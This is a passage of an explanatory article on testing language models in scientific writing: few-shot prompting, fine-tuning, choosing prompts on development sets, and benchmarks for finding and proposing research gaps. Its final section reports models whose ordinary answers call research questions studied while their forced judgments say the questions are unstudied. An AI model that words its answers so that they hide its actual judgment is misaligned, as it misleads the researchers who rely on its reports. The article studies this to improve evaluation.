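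In AcademicEval, adding two examples increased the input from about 10,000 tokens to about 30,000. Only three of the models could take inputs that long, and the related-work inputs were too long even for those. This left nine combinations of model and task. With randomly chosen example papers, BERTScore fell in eight of the nine, by at most 1.2 points. The win rate assigned by the judge also fell in eight, while ROUGE-L rose in five and fell in four.

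Zhang and colleagues' overlap scores don't support their conclusion that co-authors' papers generally make better examples than random papers. In 18 comparisons on BERTScore and ROUGE-L, co-authors' papers did better in four, worse in eight and the same in six. The judge preferred introductions written with co-authors' papers for all three models, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. But with about 420 test papers, the margin of error on a single win rate is nearly five points, so this small benefit may be due to chance.

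In SciIG, ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.440 to 0.446, which is about four more shared words in a 600-word introduction. But readers' grades also rose, most of all for summarizing contributions (3.30 to 4.20) and using citations.

### How all three can be true

The zero-shot prompts differed in how much detail they gave, so examples could add much less information in AcademicEval and SciIG than in MASSW. MASSW's title prompt required only a concise title that reflected the paper's core aspects. AcademicEval's prompts specified a length for titles, abstracts and introductions, and the order of topics in an introduction. SciIG's zero-shot test used its most detailed prompt, which specified the number, length and content of the paragraphs.

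The examples also used different amounts of the available input. AcademicEval's examples took up about two-thirds of the input, and its models, from 2024, had input limits of 32,000 tokens. A SciIG example contains the abstracts of the cited papers and an introduction, but not the whole paper, and LLaMA 4 Maverick accepts a million tokens.

The measures also respond to different things. An example introduction can show a model how to use three citations to build an argument, which a reader would notice but which would hardly change the ROUGE-1 score. The fall in the judge's citation score is harder to explain. With examples, LLaMA cited more of the authors' papers (about 8.1 of 13, up from 7.5), which gave the judge more sentences to find fault with.

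The judge's grades may also be wrong. The judge's citation score fell every time citation precision rose across five SciIG prompts: the three instruction levels, one that asked for reasoning first, and the three-shot prompt. Readers graded three of these prompts and ranked them in the same order as citation precision did. Three prompts are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to trust the judge's citation score least.

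If the difference in grades in the readers' study varies by about a point from paper to paper, as assumed earlier, the margin of error for 20 papers is about 0.44. Seven of the ten gains are larger than that, but they aren't independent findings, because one reader graded all ten criteria for a paper and a good overall impression could raise every grade. The gain in citation use is probably real for these texts, but its size is uncertain and it may not apply to other models.

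The SciIG tables also seem to contain a mistake. In the comparison of models, LLaMA's key-phrase scores are 0.346 for faithfulness to the title and abstract and 0.239 for consistency with the published introduction. In the comparison of prompts, the same run has these two scores swapped.

In the results as printed, examples made the introductions more consistent with the published ones. With the rows corrected, faithfulness rises from 0.346 to 0.369 and consistency stays near 0.24. The correction fits the rise in another score, from 0.437 to 0.476, which measures the share of key phrases in the title and abstract that are also among the introduction's key phrases. Garg and colleagues also say that three examples raised scores on SummaC-ZS, a faithfulness measure, but their tables don't include these scores.

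### Detailed instructions compared with examples

LLaMA's results on the NAACL papers show the effect of changing the instructions as well as adding examples.

| Prompt | ROUGE-1 | Citation precision | Citation recall | Judge's citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.426 | 0.838 | 0.633 | 0.849 |
| Medium | 0.451 | 0.855 | 0.619 | 0.839 |
| Detailed | 0.440 | 0.936 | 0.557 | 0.805 |
| Detailed, with three examples | 0.446 | 0.952 | 0.608 | 0.782 |
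| Detailed, with reasoning first | 0.423 | 0.894 | 0.535 | 0.824 |

Changing the instructions moved ROUGE-1 by up to 2.8 points, while adding three examples moved it by 0.6. The medium prompt, which asks for the context, the gap and the contribution without fixing the number of paragraphs, scored higher than the detailed prompt with three examples. A tester with limited time would probably improve ROUGE-1 more by rewriting the instructions than by collecting examples.

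Adding examples to the detailed prompt did improve citations, recovering two-thirds of the recall lost with that prompt without reducing precision. The examples may have counteracted the prompt's strict format, which published introductions seldom follow. Garg and colleagues did not add examples to the short or medium prompt, so we can't tell whether those combinations would have done better.

Asking for reasoning first had mixed results. In the case study, LLaMA printed its planning notes and headings along with the introduction. A tester should remove such notes before scoring. Garg and colleagues report that the plain detailed prompt beat the reasoning prompt on every criterion with human readers, but in their grades the reasoning prompt scored higher on five of the ten. Its apparent lead on key-phrase faithfulness shrinks after the correction above, from 0.361 against 0.239 to 0.361 against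 0.346.

### Why a small fine-tuned model can win

Fine-tuning works like a prompt with thousands of examples. The model learns the length, phrasing and choice of content that a collection of papers has in common. Overlap metrics give higher scores to text that shares these features, which helps explain why the fine-tuned PEGASUS model beat zero-shot GPT-3.5 on titles.

Rehman and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8B are better evidence for this. On 1,000 language technology papers, the model scored 32.9% on ROUGE-1 without extra training, 45.3% after training on computer science titles, and 47.1% after training on social science titles. A model can't learn much about language technology from social science papers, so most of the gain must have come from learning what a title looks like.

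The untuned model was also an unusually weak baseline. Rehman and colleagues appear to have used the basic version of LLaMA-3-8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions. Such a model tends to continue a text instead of carrying out a request, which would explain why it wrote summaries when asked for titles. A fairer baseline would be the instruction-following version with a few example titles in its prompt.

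The study that compared GPT-3.5 with PEGASUS should have given GPT-3.5 examples too. In MASSW, two examples raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score for titles by 2.7 points, about two-thirds of PEGASUS's 3.9-point lead in the other study. The data and inputs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the lead came from prompting GPT-3.5 without examples.

A higher overlap score doesn't make PEGASUS the better assistant, because an author can't ask it for a title that mentions the patient group or for a reason to prefer one title over another. Rehman and colleagues limited their models to 512 tokens of input and 20 of output, and some titles broke off midway, such as one by a fine-tuned T5 model that ended "for entailment trees: a". A fine-tuned model also learns the flaws in its training titles. If half the titles in a journal overstate their findings, copying them closely will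 raise the score.

A small model may still be the sensible choice for one narrow task repeated thousands of times. PEGASUS, for example, took about 23 minutes to train on 8,120 papers with a single graphics processor.

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than style when the task has a right answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested models on predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. After training on 10,619 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

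Before training, the small model was right only 20% or 30% of the time (the paper gives both figures), far below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of its improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer in a usable form, but that can't explain why it scored 27 points above chance after training. It may have learned which kinds of method tend to win on these benchmarks, since many of the same benchmarks appear in both the training and test pairs.

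### Whether examples still help reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Mule and colleagues tested GPT-5 on their 869 test pairs with and without three examples, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% |

Adding examples changed the score by at most 0.69 points, or six pairs, which is well within chance. Going from low to high effort without examples raised it by 3.45 points, or 30 pairs.

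Examples helped a little more in text classification. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's results by 1% to 3%, and by nearly 4% on a sarcasm test. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although it lost 4.3% in one setting. Small models also gained a lot in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, where Gemma-2-9B scored 12.0% with no examples, 36.8% with two, and only 41.4% with eight.

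Long examples can lower accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), a study of problem solving, the first examples improved accuracy, but as the prompt grew, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. Shortening the prompt by removing examples recovered some of the loss. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked solutions in the prompt lowered the scores of open reasoning models on hard mathematics and science questions, including some models that had trained on solutions in the same style.

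These results fit the older evidence from writing tests. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples mainly helped strong models match the expected answer format and rarely improved their reasoning. A capable model that already understands a request for an abstract gains little from three example abstracts. It may still need examples of an unusual format, such as a journal's structured summary or a lab's way of presenting contributions.

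None of these studies had a large reasoning model write part of a paper. Their tasks have short, checkable answers, so the results can't show whether examples would improve such a model's use of citations in an introduction, as they seemed to for LLaMA. Finding out would require testing the model on writing introductions.

### Choosing a prompt on a development set

Testing many prompts on the same papers and reporting the best one inflates the result. Suppose a tester tries seven prompts, as Garg and colleagues did, and all are equally good. If chance typically moves each prompt's average grade on 20 papers by 0.22 points, the best of the seven will look about 0.30 points better than it really is, and that advantage will disappear on new papers.

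The remedy is to choose the prompt on a development set, a group of papers that the final test doesn't use. Popp and colleagues did this by setting aside one paper per author for development and another for the test. They also built a second test set from 328 authors whose work appeared nowhere in the training data. The same approach works for a smaller test:

1. Before writing any prompts, divide the papers into about ten for examples, 50 for development and at least 200 for the final test. Keep each research group's papers together, because groups reuse their own phrasing.
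2. Choose one main measure, such as the share of citations that support their claims. Record output length and missing answers as well.
3. Write a short and a detailed set of instructions. Run each with no examples and with three, which makes four prompts per model.
4. Run all four on the development papers, with the same input and temperature. If the temperature is above 0, generate at least three drafts per paper.
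5. Read twenty outputs from each prompt and look for facts, claims or citations copied from the examples.
6. Revise the prompts, allowing every model the same number of revisions. Repeat the best few-shot prompt with three different examples.
7. Choose one prompt per model. If two are within the margin of error, take the shorter one.
8. Run the chosen prompts once on the test papers, and report the development and test scores side by side.

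The tester should also use the development papers to choose a fine-tuned model's settings, such as the number of training rounds. The tester should then compare the fine-tuned model with a general model given a well-chosen prompt, since beating a hasty zero-shot prompt is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps.

The test score will usually be a little lower than the development score. If it is much lower, the prompt probably suited the development papers too closely. Improving the prompt is fine, but the old test papers then become development papers, and the next final score has to come from new test papers.

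## Testing whether a model can find research gaps

An introduction has to name a research gap, but in the tests of introductions, the abstract and cited papers given to models largely revealed the question the authors had already chosen. Researchers also want models to find gaps themselves. They use "gap finding" to mean extracting a gap that a paper states, inferring one that it leaves unstated, or proposing one after reading a body of literature. A model can be good at one task and poor at another. The invented study of night-shift nurses illustrates how the tasks differ.

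| Task | Example | Where the right answer comes from | How that answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | The paper states that no study has followed napping nurses for longer than a year | Sentences that people marked as gaps | People mark only some of the gaps, so a correct extra one counts as an error |
| Inferring | The nurses chose whether to nap, so the effect of assigned naps is unknown | A sentence the tester hid, a flaw the tester planted, reviewers' criticisms, or the authors' own verdict | A text supports several sound inferences, and the answer key may contain only one |
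| Proposing | After reading forty papers on fatigue, the model suggests comparing nap rooms with shorter shifts | A later paper, a published review, or expert ratings | A good idea that nobody has pursued matches nothing, and experts disagree |

None of these answers shows that a gap is still open, which takes a separate search of the literature.

### Extracting gaps that a paper states

*GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on extracting and inferring research gaps, mostly in biomedical texts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, three of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemma 2. Anyone can download the Llama and Gemma models and run them privately, which matters for unpublished manuscripts.

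They call a gap explicit if the wording signals it, as in "remains unknown" or "further research is needed". They also accept weaker signals, such as "may lead to", which is generous because a hedge limits a claim without identifying anything to study.

The first texts were 286 paragraphs from international assessments of biodiversity, in which people had marked 657 gap statements. A model's extract counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a marked statement was above 0.55. Some correct answers fail this test. If the marked sentence has 30 words and the model copies only the 10 that name the gap, precision is 10/10 and recall is 10/30. F1 is then 2 × 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.50, so the extract counts as an error. Copying 12 of the 30 words would score 0.57 and pass.

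The second set came from papers on COVID-19, in which people had marked only one gap per section, although many sections contain several. Salem and colleagues therefore didn't penalize extra answers and counted only how many of the 973 marked statements each model found. The table shows the results when models received the whole text, along with results from the inference test described below.

| Model | Biodiversity, stated gaps (F1) | COVID-19, stated gaps found | Unstated gaps matched (of 212) |
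|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 60.6% | 179 (84.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 25.9% | 171 (80.7%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 43.1% | 171 (80.7%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.83 | 39.6% | 163 (76.9%) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.78 | 38.9% | 135 (63.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 17.4% | 65 (30.7%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 17.4% | 48 (22.6%) |

GPT-4o scored low on the biodiversity paragraphs because it left out many of the gaps. Its precision was the highest of the seven models, at 0.84, but its recall was only 0.42. If it had found the gaps but quoted them too briefly, the failed matches would have lowered its precision too.

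The COVID-19 scores favor models that extract a lot, and GPT-5 produced the most extracts. Salem and colleagues checked the unmarked extracts for phrases from a dictionary of terms that signal missing knowledge. Such a phrase shows that a sentence expresses uncertainty, but a person still has to judge whether the sentence names a gap. A tester could have people read a random hundred of the unmarked extracts and estimate precision from those.

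Small models can't always take in a whole section, so long texts may need to be split. Salem and colleagues call it safe to cut the text into pieces of up to 1,000 words. That held on the biodiversity paragraphs, where GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.74. On the COVID-19 papers, however, GPT-4o mini found 43.1% of the marked gaps in whole sections and only 30.9% in pieces. Given these mixed results, it is worth testing both ways on the papers at hand.

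### Inferring gaps that a paper leaves unsaid

An implicit gap may be a missing link in a chain of claims, for example, or conflicting findings that a paper leaves unresolved. To test whether models can infer such gaps, Salem and colleagues collected 212 paragraphs from 137 biomedical articles. Each paragraph ended with a statement about what future research should do. The researchers hid that statement and asked the model to infer it from the rest of the paragraph.

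They prompted the models with a method called TABI, short for Toulmin-Abductive Bucketed Inference. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed everyday arguments as a claim, the evidence for it, and a rule that links the two. Abductive reasoning moves from observations to the conclusion that best explains them. The model has to write out four things:

- **Claim:** the gap it has inferred.
- **Grounds:** the passages that support the claim.
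- **Warrant:** one sentence explaining why those passages lead to the claim.
- **Bucket:** whether the claim is more or less probable.

Suppose a paragraph reports that a compound improves a biomarker in mice, and that this biomarker poorly predicts how human patients fare. These two facts are the grounds. The warrant might be that doctors can learn little from a change in a marker that doesn't track patients' health. The claim is that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. Writing out the argument lets a reader check whether the grounds misstate the paper and whether the warrant connects them to the claim.

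GPT-5 matched the hidden statement in 84.4% of the 212 paragraphs. It beat GPT-4o by only eight paragraphs, which could easily be chance. (Salem and colleagues report 77.89% for Llama-3.3-70B, but 163 of 212 is 76.9%.) Every model's prompt included three worked examples. Without them, even GPT-5 wrote vague restatements or unsupported speculation, and its accuracy fell sharply.

Most models in the table did better on unstated gaps than on the stated gaps in the COVID-19 papers, though inferring a gap should be harder than copying one. The matching rule probably explains much of this. RoBERTa, a separate language model, estimated the probability that the tested model's claim and the hidden statement follow from each other, and a probability above 0.4 counted as a match. Such models usually divide the probability among "follows", "contradicts" and "neither", so a claim could count as a match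 with 0.41 for "follows" and 0.59 for "neither".

The model also succeeded on a paragraph if any of its claims matched. Suppose an unrelated claim on the same subject matches 20% of the time. A model that makes one claim would then succeed by luck on 20% of paragraphs, and a model that makes five would succeed on 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Salem and colleagues don't report how many claims each model made. A simple control would be to measure the rate of lucky matches by scoring each model's claims against the hidden statement from a different paragraph on a similar subject.

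The buckets were meant to test whether a model can distinguish its strong inferences from its weak ones. Between 10% and 24% of the correct claims were in the "less probable" bucket, but random sorting could produce a similar figure. If a model put 80 of its 100 claims in the "more probable" bucket at random, about 20% of its correct claims would end up in the other one. A better test is to compare the percentage of claims in each bucket that are correct.

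The hidden statements also make the task easier than it sounds. An author who ends a paragraph by naming a gap has usually arranged the evidence to lead there, so the model is completing the author's argument. When a paper's authors never noticed the gap, the relevant facts may be scattered across the paper.

### Asking authors about gaps in their own papers

Salem and colleagues ran a small pilot on full papers with GPT-4o alone. The model read about two dozen papers from fields such as immunology and astrophysics, then listed implied gaps and suggested future research. Eighteen of the papers' corresponding authors judged the results.

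The authors agreed that 83.3% of the gaps were real. They fully agreed that 56% were still open and partly agreed on another 25.9%. They judged 65% of the suggested research directions valid and mostly rejected the others as infeasible, for example because of technical limits or cost.

The paper describes the 83.3% as a share of participants, but 25.9% can't be a share of 18 people. All these figures fit 54 judgments, three per author, so they are probably shares of gaps. Each author's three judgments aren't independent, so the true margin of error is wide.

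Authors are good judges of whether a model has misread their papers. However, they may accept a gap too easily if it makes their field look important, or dismiss one that exposes a weakness. The pilot also had no human-written gaps for comparison, and agreement with the model's gaps doesn't show which ones it missed. A tester could ask each author to write down three gaps before seeing the model's list, then mix three from a colleague into that list.

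### Planting flaws in good papers

Testing which gaps a model misses requires papers with known gaps. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) creates such papers by introducing flaws into good ones. Its benchmark, LimitGen, covers limitations, which are gaps within a single study, such as a missing comparison.

The test started with 500 papers on language processing from the spring of 2024. For each paper, specialists chose suitable flaws from a list of 11 types, and GPT-4o rewrote the relevant passages to introduce them, for example by deleting an ablation study, removing a competing method from the comparison, or swapping a dataset for an unsuitable one. People then checked that the text still read properly and that the new flaw was the most serious one of its kind in the paper. This produced 1,000 flawed versions.

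Each model was told which aspect of the paper to examine (methodology, experimental design, analysis of results, or use of the literature) and listed the most important limitations it found. A model succeeded if one of its top three limitations was the planted flaw. People checked the results in the table, which cover 100 papers. In MARG, several copies of GPT-4o mini divide up the work.

| System | Found the planted flaw | Found it with related papers supplied |
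|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0% | – |
| MARG | 54.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 31.5% | 35.4% |

The models are from 2024, so the gap between them and people may have narrowed. GPT-4o also had an unusual advantage over the other single models because it had planted the flaws, and it may have been better at noticing passages it had written itself.

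Naming the aspect lets a model succeed without reading the paper. Methodology has only two types of flaw, analysis of results has two, use of the literature has three, and experimental design has four. A model that always gave the same three stock criticisms for each aspect could name 10 of the 11 types. GPT-4o's score shows that it did not do this consistently, but a tester should still run the models on the papers without the planted flaws and count how often they name those flaws anyway.

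Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade how closely each answer fitted the planted flaw, from 1 to 5, with 0 for answers that named the wrong type. GPT-4o's own answers averaged 1.34 and named the right type in 52.0% of papers, according to the automatic check. Its average grade when it named the right type was therefore 1.34 / 0.52, or about 2.6, compared with about 4.1 for people by the same calculation. For example, the models' answers were often right that a comparison was missing but vague about which one.

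### What related papers add

The second column of the table shows the effect of literature retrieval, in which a program searches for related papers and adds them to the model's input. Without information about which dataset is standard, a model is unlikely to identify that a study omits it. Xu and colleagues collected about 20 papers from Semantic Scholar for each test paper, had GPT-4o mini rank them by similarity, and supplied relevant content from the top five.

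This helped GPT-4o and MARG far more than the others. They improved mostly in how often they found the flaw. GPT-4o's average grade for a correct type rose only slightly, from about 2.6 to 2.7.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on five biomedical papers and five on computer networks. Specialists in those fields made 32 damaged examples from the papers. With retrieval, GPT-4o found 8 of the 16 biomedical flaws instead of 5, and 9 of the 16 network flaws instead of 6. Retrieval also helped in the main result, but three extra flaws in each field are too few to estimate how much it helps.

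For the other half of the benchmark, they collected real criticisms from the public reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, about six per paper. They scored the overlap between the reviewers' list and the model's list with the Jaccard index, which is the number of criticisms in both lists divided by the number of different criticisms overall. If the reviewers list six criticisms, the model lists four and two are the same, the index is 2 / (6 + 4 − 2), or 25%.

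GPT-4o scored 15.9%, and retrieval raised this to only 18.8%. The improvement was much larger when specialists graded the same kind of output, with the average grade for soundness rising from 2.84 to 3.97 out of 5. Retrieval seems to have helped the model write sound criticisms that the reviewers hadn't made. The relevance of the retrieved papers also mattered. In a test with GPT-4o mini, the five most similar papers raised soundness by 0.77 points, compared with 0.09 for the five least similar.

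Xu and colleagues don't report how much one reviewer's list overlaps with another's. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether 18.8% is poor or about what a second reviewer would achieve.

### Why planted flaws may be easier than real ones

A mistake planted to test a model has to get past only the tester's checks, while real mistakes have survived their authors' reading and often peer review. The edit can also leave traces. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. People examined 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

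Their review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. They then ran it on papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error. It raised a problem similar to the authors' stated reason in 26% of these papers, and exactly the same problem in 16%.

Planted errors are easier to find, but by less than this difference suggests. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match. One note gave the reason as "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the review had questioned the algorithm in that lemma, but this counted as a miss under the strict rule. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports a similar drop from artificial errors to real published corrections, though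 not in research papers.

Testers can make planted errors much harder to find. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert 713 errors that would invalidate a central claim, and filtered out the trivial ones. GPT-5, the best of five models, ranked the faulty passage among the ten most suspicious only 39.1% of the time. Detection rates from different benchmarks can't be compared, because they depend partly on how hard the testers made the errors.

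Spotting deleted text is the closest match to finding research gaps, because the model has to notice that something is missing. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests models on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Models soon found nearly every error in the first version, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In the final version, the best system (GPT-5.5) caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported every measure they took.

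GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers but wrote 512 comments to do so, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 comments. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct, so the test can't show which model would waste less of a reader's time.

Planted flaws are useful for comparing models under identical conditions and finding which kinds of omission models overlook, but they don't show how often a model would find gaps in ordinary papers. LimitGen's 11 types of flaw also reflect what its designers thought of. The list was made for language processing and leaves out the weaknesses that matter most in a nursing trial, such as patients dropping out.

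### Proposing gaps from 102 articles

A review author needs to identify gaps in a whole literature, which no single paper's text can supply. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM to name the research gaps left by the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. The two experts who graded the tools' other texts also rated these answers blind, on criteria such as accuracy, insight and usefulness.

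The same request led the tools to do different tasks:

- **NotebookLM** listed four gaps and presented each as one that the articles had named, such as the poor understanding of storms that start overnight above the surface. This is extraction.
- **Codex** presented its gaps as inferences from comparing the articles. It proposed defining the term "Spanish plume", tracing the origin of the air across many events, and studying plumes that produced no storms, among others.
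- **Claude Code** separated the gaps that authors had stated from those it had inferred. The inferred ones included a test for deciding whether an event is a Spanish plume, and a comparison of the mechanisms proposed for starting storms.

The lead author of the published review gave Claude's answer the highest rating and NotebookLM's the lowest. He said that all three tools strayed into broader subjects, but that Claude's answer was the most focused and the only one to give the source of its gaps. The other expert rated the three answers about equally and called NotebookLM's "fine, but quite uninsightful".

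Codex and Claude also came close to the published review's recommendations, which include keeping to the original definition, calculating the path of the air, and studying plumes without storms. NotebookLM only partly matched one of them.

The prompt probably helped the tools, because four of the ten themes it asked them to discuss reflected concerns raised in the published review, such as the different uses of the term and the evidence for where the air comes from. A tool that had just written several paragraphs on confused terminology would naturally list the lack of a clear definition as a gap. The lead author may also have preferred proposals that resembled his own. Each tool answered only once, so the ranking could change on a second run.

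A better test of whether a model can propose research gaps would ask for gaps without the other themes and include a meteorologist's list among the anonymous answers. Claude's labels, "stated" and "inferred", are worth including in any prompt because a reader can check a stated gap by finding the sentence but has to judge an inferred one from the evidence.

### Bridging and combining existing work

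The Spanish plume test can show whether a few proposals are sensible. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked instead for patterns across thousands of proposals. The study took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each one, a program identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and wrote a new idea, with a motivation and a method.

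Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the ideas from the published papers and the models into seven kinds of motivation and seven of method. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the authors on 150 papers, with a kappa above 0.8 for both. The table shows the share of ideas whose main motivation was to connect separate lines of work, and the share whose main method was to combine or unify existing approaches.

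| Source of ideas | Motivation: connect separate work | Method: combine existing approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Nine models (range) | 47.1–64.2% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 71.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 59.1% | 30.7% |

Even the model that bridged least did so about four times as often as the published authors. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. For motivations, this share was about 35% for the two closest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since the lowest bridging share is 35 points above the human one, excess bridging accounts for nearly all of that difference.

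Human authors proposed changing something specific more often than the models did. When another model reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was a form of "replace" for 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of ideas from the two models in this analysis (Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). It was a form of "integrate" for 2.4% of human ideas and 34.2% of the models' ideas. The two models' ideas for the same paper were also more similar to each other than to the published idea.

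Giving the two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts moved their ideas slightly further from the human pattern. Reasoning moved them further still, as the table shows.

The task itself encourages bridging, since a model asked for gaps across six abstracts will look for connections. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and found the same preference, but they always supplied a small set of related papers. The published researchers had other sources of ideas, such as failed experiments, instruments they already owned, and conversations with colleagues. Their ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. A closer comparison would give researchers the same abstracts and an hour to write ideas.

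Connecting separate literatures is also a respectable way to find a gap, and Swanson's early scheme did this. The study measures what kinds of ideas models produce, not how good they are. A researcher who brainstorms with a model risks getting a list of mostly the same type of idea. A tester can check for this by labelling a hundred proposals by type and comparing each type's share with its share in the field's recent papers.

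### When a good proposal matches nothing

Many tests of the ideas that models propose use a published paper as the right answer. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, extracted questions, background and hypotheses from papers in 12 disciplines, then tested whether models could rebuild the hypotheses. Such a test can be scored automatically, and the right answer is at least an idea that researchers thought worth pursuing.

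A literature usually leaves many good questions open, so a model can propose good ones and still be marked wrong. Suppose there are 20 equally good questions about fatigue in hospitals, and the tester's answer is the one studied in a later paper. A model that proposes five of the 20 has a 25% chance of including it. If the tester accepts any of three later papers on different questions, the chance rises to 60%. The same proposals can therefore score very differently depending on how many later papers the tester collected.

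Later papers are also a biased sample of good questions. Researchers choose questions they can fund and finish, and journals prefer studies that worked. A model could raise its score by proposing whatever is fashionable, or score well because it saw the later paper in training. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) also objects to scoring by overlap with a single paper, because this penalizes legitimate departures from that paper and doesn't show whether the plan could be carried out.

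*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by comparing proposals with everything a research community later published. Models that could search the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A judge then compared these with papers from 2026 on points such as the research problem, approach and plan.

The 2026 papers matched one another only 10.5% to 13.9% of the time on this measure. The models reached about 18% of that human level on average. They often chose the same problems as the human authors but seldom the same approaches.

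A high match score didn't mean good proposals. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet eleven experienced reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and had the highest rating of the models, 46.9.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. The reviewers read 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which.

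| Machine proposals | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a 2026 paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Matched no 2026 paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

They conclude that unmatched proposals tend to be weaker. This is reasonable for expected success, but the overall ratings differ by barely a point, so the evidence that a match indicates quality is modest. Reviewers suspected that 86% of the proposals were machine-written, which may have lowered the ratings. But they suspected the same share in both groups, so this can't explain the difference between the groups.

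An LLM judge can replace the match, but its ratings can differ from those of human experts. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. The LLM judges rated the models' questions as more novel, while human experts preferred the published ones. The experts found many of the models' questions too narrow or too closely tied to one source paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues treat the published question as one of many valid ones and don't count low overlap with it as a failure.

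A tester who has to score proposals can combine the methods and reduce the weaknesses of each:

1. Limit the models to papers published before a fixed date, and collect all the later papers on the topic that can be found.
2. Record which proposals match a later paper, and score the later papers against one another in the same way to get a human baseline.
3. Take random samples of matched and unmatched proposals, and add some written by researchers who saw only the same earlier papers.
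4. Have two specialists rate every item in the samples for importance and feasibility, without seeing who wrote it or whether it matched.
5. Report the ratings of matched and unmatched proposals separately. If they are about equal, the match score is measuring popularity more than quality.

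## Checking whether a proposed question is still open

Before spending a year on a proposed gap, a researcher has to ask whether anyone has already studied the question and whether it is worth studying. The literature contains the answer to the first question, though it may be hard to find. The second is a matter of expert opinion, and experts often disagree. Current models are much better at judging whether a question has been studied than whether it is worth studying, but the wording of their ordinary answers often obscures their correct judgments.

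### The same question asked in two ways

Zyskind took his 40 questions from the highest-rated papers accepted at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, that had no public version before July 2026. He removed any names the papers had coined, which would have made it obvious that a question was new. Six systems then answered each question twice, in separate sessions:

- **Ordinary answer:** a researcher who is about to start a project asks whether anyone has already studied the question.
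- **Forced judgment:** the model must answer yes or no, give the probability of an earlier study, and name that study if it answers yes.

Each system based both of its answers on the papers it had found in its own search, so any difference between the answers can't come from the evidence.

Two other models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "open" or "hedged". The hedged answers include those that call the question partly studied, and those that call it open but describe earlier work as having done most of it. The reporting gap compares the two kinds of answer:

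- reporting gap = share of questions the model judges unstudied − share of ordinary answers that plainly call the question open

GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions unstudied (98%) but stated this plainly in only three of its ordinary answers (8%), a gap of 90 percentage points.

One question was whether a model can use a few of a person's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. Asked whether this had already been studied, GPT-6 Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When forced to choose, Sol answered no and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%. The paper it had cited tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

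The table gives the results for all six systems, first with each system's own search, then with the same list of papers for all of them. Some differences are a point off because of rounding.

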